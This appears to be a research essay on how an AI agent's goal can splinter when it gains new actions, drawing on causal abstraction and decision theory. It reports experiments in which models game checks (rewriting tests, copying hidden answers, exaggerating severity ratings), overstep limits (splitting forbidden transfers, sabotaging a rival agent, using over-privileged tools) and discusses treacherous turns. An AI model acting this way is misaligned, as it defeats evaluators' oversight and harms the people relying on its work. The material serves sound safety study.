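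In those examples the AI meets new situations or notices new features. Armstrong also considers correlations that the AI breaks by its own choices. For example, "enforce the law" combines what the law is and whether anyone enforces it. In training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. Once the AI is powerful, the law depends on what the AI does. Armstrong counts this as another form of splintering and suggests that an AI should treat it with extra caution.

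Suppose a hundred drivers a day break a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and the AI catches 60 of them. If the AI gains enough influence to have the limit raised to 250, nobody breaks it, so no offence goes unpunished. The AI may understand drivers and parliaments exactly as well as before. Its detailed model could always have predicted the effect of a higher limit, but the interventions available to the AI did not include setting the limit. Now that they do, its goal might mean either enforcing the law as it stood in training or enforcing whatever law there is.

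Whether this reward splintered on the day the AI gained its influence depends on what "the world in general" includes. If it includes everything that is physically possible, the reward had already splintered in training, when the AI could do nothing about the law. If it includes only what the AI can meet or bring about, the new influence caused the splintering. Armstrong's proposed test fits the second reading better, because it compares what the AI could expect to get by maximising each candidate reward separately with what it could get by maximising a mixture of them, and both depend on what the AI can do. By that test, the smile and contentment readings of "happy" didn't conflict until the assistant could produce a smile more easily than it could do the work.

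### Does the cause matter?

A reader who commented on Armstrong's work objected that it links splintering too closely to changes of circumstances. In the reader's example, a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by colour. It then gets white cats and black dogs wrong, although its features and model have not changed. On this view, a change of circumstances happens to a system, whereas splintering is something a learning system does to itself when it revises its model.

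Armstrong replied by asking why the distinction mattered, since insights about one case may well carry over to the other. The reader answered that it matters for prevention. Engineers can guard against changed circumstances by improving the environment or making the system detect that its inputs no longer resemble its training data, whereas guarding against bad revisions means building the learning system so that dangerous ones are less likely. The reader agreed that once things have gone wrong the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself, without anyone turning it off. In AXRP's podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the host asked whether the idea was about learning how the world works or also about going somewhere new where things are slightly different. Armstrong answered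 that these all lie "on a continuum".

Armstrong seems right about what to do afterwards. An agent that no longer knows what "happy" refers to has to find out, and it makes little difference whether a discovery or a new tool caused the confusion. But the reader's point about prevention is a good one, and it applies with more force to new actions than to either of the causes in the exchange. People usually give an agent new actions on purpose, by connecting a tool or widening a permission. So there is a moment when somebody can check the agent's goal against the new action, or decide not to grant it. Discoveries don't come with a moment like that. (An agent that invents its own tools doesn't provide one either.)

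### More possibilities, more problems

*Context disaster*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting that engineers could rely on testing an AI while it is weak and letting it become powerful only if it behaves well. One of these reasons is "more possibilities, more problems".

Let V be people's true values, with V = 0 for the outcome if nobody runs the AI at all, and let U be the goal that the AI pursues. At time t the AI can choose from a narrow set of policies, Π₁. At a later time u it can choose from a wider set, Π₂. Call the policy with the highest expected U in the narrow set π₁, and the one with the highest expected U in the wider set π₂. The problem arises when

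E[V | π₁] > 0 at time t, but E[V | π₂] < 0 at time u.

At time t, both the AI and its programmers expect a good result from π₁. At time u, the AI expects a result that people would hate, but goes ahead because it maximises U. Its goal hasn't changed. The article's example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by pleasing its users. Later it could give people heroin, stretch their mouths with steel fingers, or fill the reachable galaxies with molecular smiley faces.

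This differs from what the article calls a "treacherous turn", because here the AI expects π₁ to turn out well. In a treacherous turn, the AI already knows at time t that people won't like where its plans lead, and it behaves well for the time being so that nobody changes its goal.

One reason a wider choice tends to be worse is that an agent which picks the option with the highest U tends to pick one where U is too high. Suppose every option is worth 0, and U is off by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With *n* options, U overstates the value of the highest-scoring one by (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) on average, which is a third with two options, 0.8 with nine, and 0.98 with ninety-nine. In this toy case the agent merely gets less than U predicted, since every option is worth 0. It does harm if the options with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones, as with the smiley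 faces. The article adds that programmers will have patched the failures they came across in the narrow set, which leaves the ones they never saw.

Wang and Huang (2026) make a related argument about tools in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove, from five assumptions, that an optimised agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluators don't check. They also prove that the share of quality that evaluators check falls towards zero as the agent gains tools. This is because the things that can go well or badly grow with the combinations of tools, while the resources for evaluation grow at most in proportion to the number of tools. For example, ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

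Neither argument shows that new options always do harm. A wider set also contains better policies, and if U is close enough to V, the agent will find some of them. The Arbital argument also doesn't distinguish new powers from better thinking, because its sets contain the policies that an AI can understand and invent. These sets grow both when the AI gains a robot arm and when it gets smarter.

### New gears and separate dials

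The Arbital condition and the failure of an abstraction can each occur without the other, as a single imaginary factory can show.

The factory has two machines, and a single dial sets the speed of both to anything from 0 to 3. A machine running at speed *v* makes 5*v* units a day and adds *v*²/2 to the bill for cleaning up waste. The agent in charge uses a simpler model with just the average speed *s*, the number of units N and the bill B. Its equations are N = 10*s* and B = *s*². The agent's goal is U = N, and the owners care about V = N − B.

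| Equipment | Speeds the agent chooses | Units (U) | Bill | V | Does B = *s*² still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dial, up to 3 | 3 and 3 | 30 | 9 | 21 | Yes |
| One dial, up to 12 | 12 and 12 | 120 | 144 | −24 | Yes |
| Two dials, up to 3 | 3 and 3 | 30 | 9 | 21 | No |

With new gears, the dial goes up to 12, and the agent turns it all the way. The owners would have done better to shut the factory. The agent's model is still correct. "Units", "bill" and "average speed" mean what they did before, and the agent correctly predicts the bill of 144, but ignores it because the goal doesn't include the bill. More units were better for the owners up to 50 a day and worse beyond that, and the old dial had limited output to 30.

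If the machines keep their old gears but each gets its own dial, the agent can run one at speed 1 and the other at 3. The average is 2, so the model predicts a bill of 4, but the real bill is 5. No equation based on the average can fix this, because running both machines at speed 2 gives the same average and does cost 4. The abstraction has failed, but the outcome doesn't change. The agent wants as many units as possible, so it still runs both machines at 3, which is also what the owners would choose.

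An engineer who tested only the model's predictions would approve the new gears. An engineer who tested only the agent's behaviour would approve the separate dials, and there would be no trouble until someone asked for exactly 20 units as cheaply as possible. The model gives the same bill for every way of splitting those 20 units between the machines. (When the assistant forces a smile that it has been told to count as happiness, both things go wrong together.)

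### Experiments on what agents can reach

A direct test would start with a high-level model that works for everything an agent can do, add an action while keeping the agent's goal and skill fixed, and check whether the model still works. The experiments below widen or narrow what agents can do, or study what agents choose from a wide set of actions, but none starts by checking a high-level model. For each one, we can ask whether a concept or prediction failed or the agent was just pursuing a poor goal.

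Many experiments on "more capable" agents change the agents' skill without giving them new actions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, as distinct from its capabilities. A model may know how to write an email but be unable to send one until somebody gives it an account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise separates making better choices through a fixed interface from gaining tools, and warns that using "autonomy" for both leads to misleading comparisons.

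#### Traffic, 2022

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on rewards that were slightly wrong. The agents' tasks were controlling some of the cars in simulated traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once their neural networks reached a certain size.

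Besides network size, which affects the agent's skill, the researchers varied the actions available to it in the traffic simulation. The agent chose an acceleration for each car, and the researchers rounded it to the nearest multiple of some step. With a step of 0.5, for example, a choice of 0.7 becomes 0.5, while a step of 0.1 leaves it at 0.7. As the steps became finer, the faulty reward that the agent was trained on stayed about the same, but the true reward, which reflects what people wanted, fell.

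The abrupt changes are easier to interpret because Pan and colleagues describe what the agents did. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This left the passengers in those cars stuck, but it raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down.

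"Average speed" was well defined throughout, and the simulator measured it correctly, so the problem was a badly chosen proxy. A designer might still have believed the high-level law that faster traffic means shorter commutes, and the agent found a policy under which that law fails. The policy didn't depend on a new action, since the larger and smaller networks controlled the same accelerations.

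In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy reward had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, and the agents still exploited the difference between them. Checking for such a correlation in advance would therefore not have been enough to rule out exploitation.

#### Editing the test

Software tests are a closer parallel to the forced smile. A programmer can reasonably take a passing test as a sign of working code as long as the only way to affect the result is to change the code.

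Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in standard coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so a program could pass only by violating the specification. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed, and therefore cheated, on 54% of one set of 349 tasks.

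In that set-up the models could read and edit the test files. Hiding the files from them cut cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on unaltered tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those tasks and ruled out the simplest way to cheat. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by rewriting tests. It didn't stop other methods, such as creating an object that counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with.

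Being allowed to edit a test gives a model an intervention that sets the result directly, and under that intervention a pass is no longer a sign of working code. An abstraction does fail in this sense, but that failure doesn't explain why the models cheated. Their instructions put the specification first, so the goal was not ambiguous, but they still pursued a proxy they had been told not to pursue.

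Zhong and colleagues also compared a simple set-up with one that offered more tools, including a text editor. On the larger software tasks, models with the extra tools succeeded honestly more often but also cheated more often. The researchers suspect that the models trained mostly with such tools and are therefore more inclined to cheat when they have them. If so, part of the increase in cheating comes from what the models learned in training rather than from the additional actions the tools allow.

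Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, removed agents' access to shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a folder that the task description didn't mention and copied them in two steps. After Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the search. Across the benchmark, changes like this cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), from about 6.5% of runs to under 1%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

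The list that o3 copied was correct, so it would satisfy a customer who just wanted the records. But it would mislead an evaluator who treats a correct list as evidence that the agent can search a log. Whether a correct list is a good proxy therefore depends on the purpose it is used for, even within the same run.

#### Money and privileges

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, identical prompts with and without a tool for moving money. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. In one example, the request was for $2,000. The model without the tool refused, while the model with it made two transfers of $1,000.

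With the tool, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. For Mistral, the rates were 0% and 76%. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but according to the results section, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 2% to 18% of cases in three of the categories.

The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because a model without a tool can only break a rule in words. The rules explicitly covered splitting, so gaining the tool didn't make any concept unclear. If anything acted as a proxy, it was finishing the request.

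Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, offered eleven models six tools for each of 544 tasks. Any of the six could do the job, but three had more access or authority than it required, such as a tool that opens a whole workspace to answer a question about the calendar. Qwen3-8B used one of these needlessly in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Temporary faults made a large difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool only 5 times, but turned to one 13 times after trying one lower-privilege tool and 35 times after trying two.

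All six tools complete the task, so "task done" means the same with any of them. The instructions leave out the unnecessary access, much as the factory agent's goal left out the bill. Yang and colleagues always provided all six tools, so their results show what models pick from a wide set, not what happens when the set grows.

#### Cancelling a colleague's job

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) has the most careful control. Two copies of a model each had to get a software release out by a deadline, using shared machines. Each had permission to cancel the other's jobs, although its written assignment covered only its own jobs. Kanchi kept the permissions and the task fixed and varied three things: whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, whether the list gave the consequence of doing so, and whether the reward was competitive.

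| Reward | Interference on the list? | Consequence given? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No | Either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Each number is the count of episodes with interference, out of 52 for each combination. Some of GLM-5's zeros in the top row are weak evidence because it often returned no text. The agents had the tool for cancelling jobs in every episode, so the list only drew their attention to an action they could already take. In Arbital's terms, the set of policies grew while the repertoire stayed the same.

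In its fully competitive form, the reward was 50 plus half the difference between the agent's score and its rival's. An agent that scores 0 against a rival's 100 gets a reward of 0. If it sabotages the rival so that both score 0, it gets 50, even though neither release now goes out. Every term in the formula is clear, and the agent's prediction is correct. As in the factory with new gears, the proxy is bad but the agent's model is intact.

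Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, interfered in none of 100 episodes in the same situation, while the older models interfered in about nine out of ten. The newer models' stated reasons were mostly about harm to the other agent, and less often about the limits of their own assignment. Having more actions to choose from under a bad reward therefore doesn't have to produce bad behaviour, if the model also gives weight to something the reward leaves out.

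Kanchi's other environment was a queue of computer-security incidents. Each agent had one incident to resolve and needed a scarce slot, which went to the incident with the highest severity rating. Kanchi tested two defences that block an agent from touching another's incident. When there was time to resolve both incidents, the defences cut the other agent's missed deadlines from 15 of 40 and 14 of 40 to at most 1 of 40. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Neither defence detected this, because the agent was acting within its own assignment.

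A severity rating describes how serious an incident is and also decides who goes first. It can do both as long as whoever sets it considers only the incident. If an agent sets the rating to win the slot, it still decides who goes first but no longer reliably describes how serious the incident is, so the rule "highest severity first" stops sending help where it is most needed. Of all the results here, this comes closest to an action invalidating an abstraction, although Kanchi's agents could change their own ratings from the start.

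## What does decision theory say about preferences when new acts appear?

Decision theorists face the same difficulty when they describe a choice. The description must leave out most of the world, and one detailed enough for choosing among the old options may not be detailed enough when a new one appears. Decision theory also covers utility, so one might expect it to determine how the assistant should evaluate a forced smile.

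### Savage's small worlds

*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In this theory, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a definite probability for each event.

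In one of Savage's examples, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Two states, "good" and "rotten", are enough because they determine each act's outcome. If the cook gets an incubator, what happens to an egg placed in it also depends on whether the egg is fertilised, so "good" has to be split into "good and fertilised" and "good and unfertilised".

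A person could in principle avoid such repairs by describing everything at the start and choosing one plan for their whole life. Savage calls this the "Look before you leap" principle and thinks it preposterous if carried to extremes, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People instead work with "small worlds", descriptions coarse enough to manage. Savage knew of no general rule for choosing them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians apply the theory everywhere, even though Savage restricted it to small worlds.

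Savage worried that preferences in a small world may not match those in a more detailed "grand world". For example, Jones, who is thinking of buying a convertible, may treat owning one as a definite consequence. But its value depends on whether a long holiday somewhere warm works out, so in the grand world buying the car is an act with uncertain results.

Suppose a convertible is worth 3 to Jones in a sunny summer and 1 in a rainy one, and Jones thinks the two equally likely. A ticket that wins the car only if it is sunny is then worth 1.5, and a ticket that wins it only if it rains is worth 0.5. An observer who gives the car a single value, its average of 2, will conclude that Jones puts the chance of sun at 75%, because 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. That explains Jones's choices between the tickets, but the real figure is 50%. Savage calls a small world that satisfies the postulates but may have the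 wrong probabilities a "pseudo-microcosm". (A full example would need infinitely many states.)

In a true "microcosm", the probabilities are right as well. This requires that

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

for every two prizes f and g and every small-world event B that has some chance of happening. How much better one prize is than another must not depend on which event occurs. The convertible fails the test because it beats winning nothing by 2 on average but by 3 in the sun.

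The condition covers every pair of prizes, so adding a prize can make it harder to meet but never easier, just as adding an intervention can for an abstraction. Suppose Jones could also win a sedan, worth 1.8 in any weather. Jones prefers the convertible overall but the sedan if it rains, which one of Savage's postulates rules out. No single value for each car can now explain Jones's choices, so the coarse description no longer works, even though the weather and the convertible haven't changed.

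Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he found no practical way to test for one, because the condition refers to the grand world that the person was trying to avoid describing.

### From four states to eight

Savage took the states as given. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, construct them from the available acts, so that a new act changes the states automatically. A state in their theory is a function from acts to consequences, which says what each act would lead to. With two acts (f₁ and f₂) and two consequences (c₁ and c₂), there are four:

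| Act | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
| f₂ | c₁ | c₁ | c₂ | c₂ |

If the person discovers a third act, f₃, there are 2³ = 8 states. Each old state splits in two, according to whether f₃ would lead to c₁ or c₂. For example, s₁ splits into one state where all three acts lead to c₁ and another where f₁ and f₂ lead to c₁ but f₃ leads to c₂.

Discovering a new consequence adds states without dividing the old ones. With two acts, a third consequence raises the number of states from four to 3² = 9. Karni and Vierø give option trading as an example of a new act, since it offered new ways to make and lose money but no new kind of result. Their examples of new consequences include syphilis, which Europeans did not know as a risk of sex before the voyages to the New World.

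In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø's rule runs the other way, hence "reverse Bayesianism". As states multiply, the relative probabilities of the old ones stay the same. For a new act, the rule is

π(s) / π(t) = π′(E(s)) / π′(E(t)),

where π and π′ are the old and new probabilities, s and t are old states that the person thought possible, and E(s) is the set of new states into which s has split.

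Suppose the four states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. After the agent discovers f₃, the four pairs must keep those proportions. The pairs cover every possibility, so their probabilities must also add up to 1, and each pair therefore keeps the probability of its old state. The rule doesn't determine how the 0.4 divides within the first pair. After the agent discovers a new consequence, some probability may have to shift from the old states to the new ones. If 0.2 shifts in total, the old states fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, but the rule doesn't determine that total either. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify the starting probabilities.

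*Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* fills much of the gap by assuming that acts are like independent experiments, so the result of one carries no information about the result of another. The probabilities of the new events then determine all the rest. The assumption is false for the assistant, because its user is content after a forced smile in exactly the cases where the user would have been content without one.

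### What is a discontented smile worth?

The theory carries over old preferences as well as old probabilities. Under an axiom called "invariant risk preferences", a person's ranking of lotteries over the old consequences doesn't depend on which acts are available. The new utility function can therefore agree with the old one wherever the old one applied.

Two of the assistant's old acts are doing nothing and doing the task well. Let c₁ be a content, smiling user who returns, with utility 1, and let c₂ be a discontented, unsmiling user who doesn't return, with utility 0. Doing the task well always leads to c₁, so only two of the four states are possible. Doing nothing leads to c₁ in one of these states and to c₂ in the other, and each state has probability 0.5.

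Forcing a smile is a new act. It leads to c₁ if the task would have gone well anyway, and otherwise to a new consequence, c₃, a discontented smile. Three acts and three consequences allow 27 conceivable states. The detailed causal model still permits only two of them, and reverse Bayesianism leaves the probability of each at 0.5.

Only the utility of c₃, *x*, is missing. With the penalties used earlier, a forced smile scores 0.5 + 0.5*x* − 0.1, or 0.4 + 0.5*x*, compared with 0.8 for doing the task and 0.5 for doing nothing. The assistant should force smiles if *x* is above 0.8. If *x* is below 0.2, a forced smile is worse than doing nothing. The value of *x* is 1 if "happy" means smiling and 0 if it means contented, but it could also be −1 if users feel mocked.

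Karni and Vierø's theory does not determine *x*. They assume that the agent can rank c₃ against everything else, but no axiom ties this ranking to the agent's earlier preferences. An assistant satisfies every axiom whether *x* = 1 or *x* = 0, so consistent choices are not evidence that an agent has extended its goal correctly.

If *x* lies between 0 and 1, a standard way to measure it is to ask the person who set the goal at what probability *p* they would be indifferent between c₃ for certain and a lottery that gives c₁ with probability *p* and c₂ otherwise. That *p* is *x*. This works well if the person already has a preference. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) argues that people construct their preferences, and that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of chance, which may or may not be convincing. If so, someone who had never thought about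 forced smiles would make up a value for them when asked, and might reasonably want to know more about the users first.

An agent's old preferences may help predict its preferences over new acts. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster called a theory "remarkably empty" if complete knowledge of a consumer's preferences tells us nothing about that consumer's preferences once another good appears. Karni and Vierø quote this passage in later work. An early version of their own theory, in *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2012), appealed to the idea that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs don't change. People could then value a new good by the familiar needs it serves, even if it serves them in a new mixture.

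The assistant's old cases can't determine *x*, because contentment and smiles always occurred together in them. If contentment contributes *a* to the value of a user's state and a smile contributes *b*, then *x* = *b*, but the old cases establish only that *a* + *b* = 1.

So far, c₃ has counted as an addition to the old consequences. But if "happy" always meant any user who smiles, then c₃ was already part of an old consequence, which the new act has split. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows for such splits and notes that Karni and Vierø don't. In Dietrich's theory, the utilities of consequences that survive intact may change only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant. A consequence that has split does not survive, so this rule doesn't constrain the utilities of its parts. In the assistant's case, only "unhappy"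 survives, so the old goal doesn't constrain even the utility of a content, smiling user, which would still be 1 in Karni and Vierø's theory.

### Can awareness change an old comparison?

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism, which at least seems to protect old beliefs, isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't crossed your mind. An affair now rightly seems less likely relative to friendship, although you had already considered both possibilities.

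The party is an extra possibility, whereas a new act splits old ones. Their cinema example is closer to a new act. You don't know whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you think both equally likely. Then you realize that the language could be easy or difficult. You know that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Suppose you put the chance of easy language at 80%, and the chance of a thriller at 70% if the language is easy and 30% if it is difficult. The chance of a thriller is then 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so a thriller is now about 1.6 times as likely as a comedy.

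Something similar could happen to an assistant that had judged contentment only from smiles. If it learned that a tool for forcing smiles exists, it might suspect that someone had already used the tool on its users, and so lower its estimate of how often they are content when it does nothing. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) argues more generally that the mere existence of a concept can be evidence about things a person was already aware of.

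Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can treat such cases as two steps. The person first adds the new possibility, keeping the old proportions, and then learns from it in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* gives a rule that combines the two steps and reduces to reverse Bayesianism when there is nothing to learn. Edi Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), also extended the original theory so that a new consequence can rule out old states. Steele and Stefánsson call the two-step reply ad hoc, because nothing prompts the second step. Even if the reply succeeds, reverse Bayesianism would then rule out little, since a person who may always take a second step can end up with almost any proportions. Steele and Stefánsson do accept reverse Bayesianism for pairs of possibilities that the discovery has no bearing on.

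Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem closer to the one about smiles and contentment. In the example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with the landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. As far as you know, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" are equivalent. Then you realise there might be another tenant. If the probabilities of "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must keep their old ratio, they stay equal, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

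Steele and Stefánsson's restriction seems to solve this. The new possibility bears on "a tenant" but excludes both Bob and the landlord, so only those two have to stay equal. But Mahtani has a second case with the same structure. A fair coin will be tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn some coins have Stonehenge there instead. By the same reasoning, "heads" and "lion" should stay equal. If Stonehenge gets a probability of 0.1, they get 0.45 each, which makes a fair coin less likely to land heads than tails. Obviously, "heads" and "tails" should stay equal instead. Mahtani concludes that the right answer depends on the person's dispositions towards possibilities they haven't yet considered.

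The problem is worse for utilities than for the probabilities in Mahtani's flat example, where keeping both probabilities only rules out the other tenant. In the old cases, every smiling user was worth 1 and every discontented user was worth 0. An assistant that tries to preserve both generalisations contradicts itself, because it has to value c₃ at 1 because the user smiles and at 0 because the user is discontented.

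Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before asking which probabilities to preserve. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism on the grounds that becoming aware of something always means drawing finer distinctions among existing possibilities. Philosophers have not settled the question, and Pettigrew wrote in 2022, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, that they had no satisfactory account of it.

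The source of a new idea can matter too. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a party that offers contracts without knowing the other side's costs, and may not have imagined how high they could be. Someone might point out a new possibility for strategic reasons, so it could be a mistake to assign it probability automatically. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types of opponent that the party offering contracts still can't rule out after hearing of the new possibility. An assistant that hears about a smile-forcing tool from the company selling it has a similar reason to be careful.

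### Expecting the unforeseen

An agent might do better if it expected its list of acts and consequences to be incomplete. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who anticipate discovering things they can't yet imagine. These people have beliefs about how likely a discovery is and assign a utility in advance to consequences they can't describe. An assistant of this kind could be wary of experiments that might turn up something bad. But the utility it assigns to consequences it hasn't thought of doesn't determine what a forced smile is worth once it has thought of one.

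In *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science*, a talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that hardly any general rules govern how people should respond when their awareness grows, but that surprisingly strict rules govern how they can expect to respond.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) applies the idea to agents that hold causal models. In the basic version, an agent experiments to find out which of its models is true, and abandons them all if something happens that none of them allowed. However often this happens, the agent remains certain that one of its current models is true. The paper then adds agents that know they may be missing a model, but not which one. This doubt could lead an assistant to correct a wrong equation, but not a wrong utility for c₃.

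## Should validity be indexed to what the agent can do?

An agent that expects surprises still has to decide which actions its model should cover. Nobody disputes that a causal abstraction is valid relative to an intervention set, but the definition allows any set the modeller chooses. The disagreement is about which set matters when a goal depends on the model.

### Five candidate sets

Suppose the assistant will get its camera next month. Suppose also that a photographer plans to start visiting the assistant's users and making them smile, and that a chemist somewhere could make a drug that leaves people content for an hour. The table shows whether the old model, in which happy users always return, is valid for each candidate set.

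| Intervention set | Example of what it includes | If "happy" means smiling | If "happy" means content |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do now | Doing the task well | Valid | Valid |
| What it can foresee being able to do | Using the camera | Invalid | Valid |
| What anyone or anything does to the system | The photographer's visits | Invalid | Valid |
| Whatever is physically possible | The drug | Invalid | Invalid if the drug wears off before users decide whether to return |
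| No stated set | Any change to any variable | Invalid | As in the row above |

Requiring a model to be valid only for the actions the agent can take now is the weakest requirement, so it allows the simplest model. It also allows models that are badly wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if nobody can intervene, every causal model that fits the observations is valid, including the backward model in which alarms cause disasters.

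It is also hard to say which actions the agent already has. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, counts any sequence of actions as an action. If the assistant can order a camera, wait for it and use it, it can already force a smile, though slowly.

Considering the actions an agent can foresee gaining gives some warning, but what it can foresee depends on what it knows. In Jaynes's story about argon, no physicist could have listed using a piston made of an undiscovered element as a possible action.

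It makes sense to include everyone and everything that acts on the system, because the commuting condition concerns interventions regardless of who or what carries them out. For example, a power cut can turn off the bulbs just as the occupant can.

A model that was valid for every physically possible intervention would be reliable whatever its user did, but hardly any coarse model would meet that standard. "Room temperature" would fail even for a household that owns one radiator, because very uneven heating is physically possible. Nobody could list all the physically possible interventions either.

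The remaining option is to call an abstraction valid or invalid without naming a set. What Beckers and Halpern call strong abstraction comes closest, because the abstraction map τ fixes the set. The choice of τ then does the work that the choice of interventions did before. (Some researchers hope that certain variables, known as natural latents, would be good summaries for almost any agent.)

Strong abstraction can also rule out a model whose predictions are correct. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels and a high-level model that counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. Strong abstraction requires a way to set one count while leaving the other free to take any value, and no change to the pixels does that. The model is still a τ-abstraction for changes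 that fix both counts together.

### Theories that start from actions

Beckers and Halpern mention interventions "under our control" only as one example of a set that somebody might care about. Theories that define causation in terms of actions give more support for indexing validity to what the agent can do.

These theories respond to a circularity in the usual definition of an intervention. An intervention on X is an action that changes X directly and changes other things only through X, so to tell whether an action qualifies, one must already know what X affects. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe a box with a row of meters and a row of knobs. Anyone who opens the box can follow the wires to see which knob acts on which voltage, but there is no comparable way to see which actions directly change an economy's gross national product.

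Janzing and Garrido Mejia therefore begin with a set of "elementary actions". By their definition, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes the relation. In one of their examples, a child releases a ball on a track, and light barriers further along measure its speed. An older child may release the ball from higher up, which changes the starting position but not how the measured speed depends on it. Moving the barriers changes that dependence but not the starting position. So the starting position causes the measured speed.

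For coarse variables, the direction of causation can depend on which actions are available. Suppose Y₁ copies X₁, X₂ copies Y₂, and the high-level variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys.

| Action | Change in average X | Change in average Y |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to X₁ | +1 | +1 |
| Add 2 to Y₁ | 0 | +1 |
| Add 2 to X₂ | +1 | 0 |
| Add 2 to Y₂ | +1 | +1 |

Someone who can intervene only on X₁ and Y₁ will find that the average X influences the average Y and not the reverse, while someone who can intervene only on X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite. An agent that starts with one pair and then gains access to the other can't keep either model.

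A new action can change what an old action counts as. In another of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples, a player has an urn of red and blue balls and can swap a ball for one of the other color, add a red ball, or remove a red ball. Swaps change the blue count and keep the total fixed, while adding or removing red balls leaves the blue count unchanged. So by the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones.

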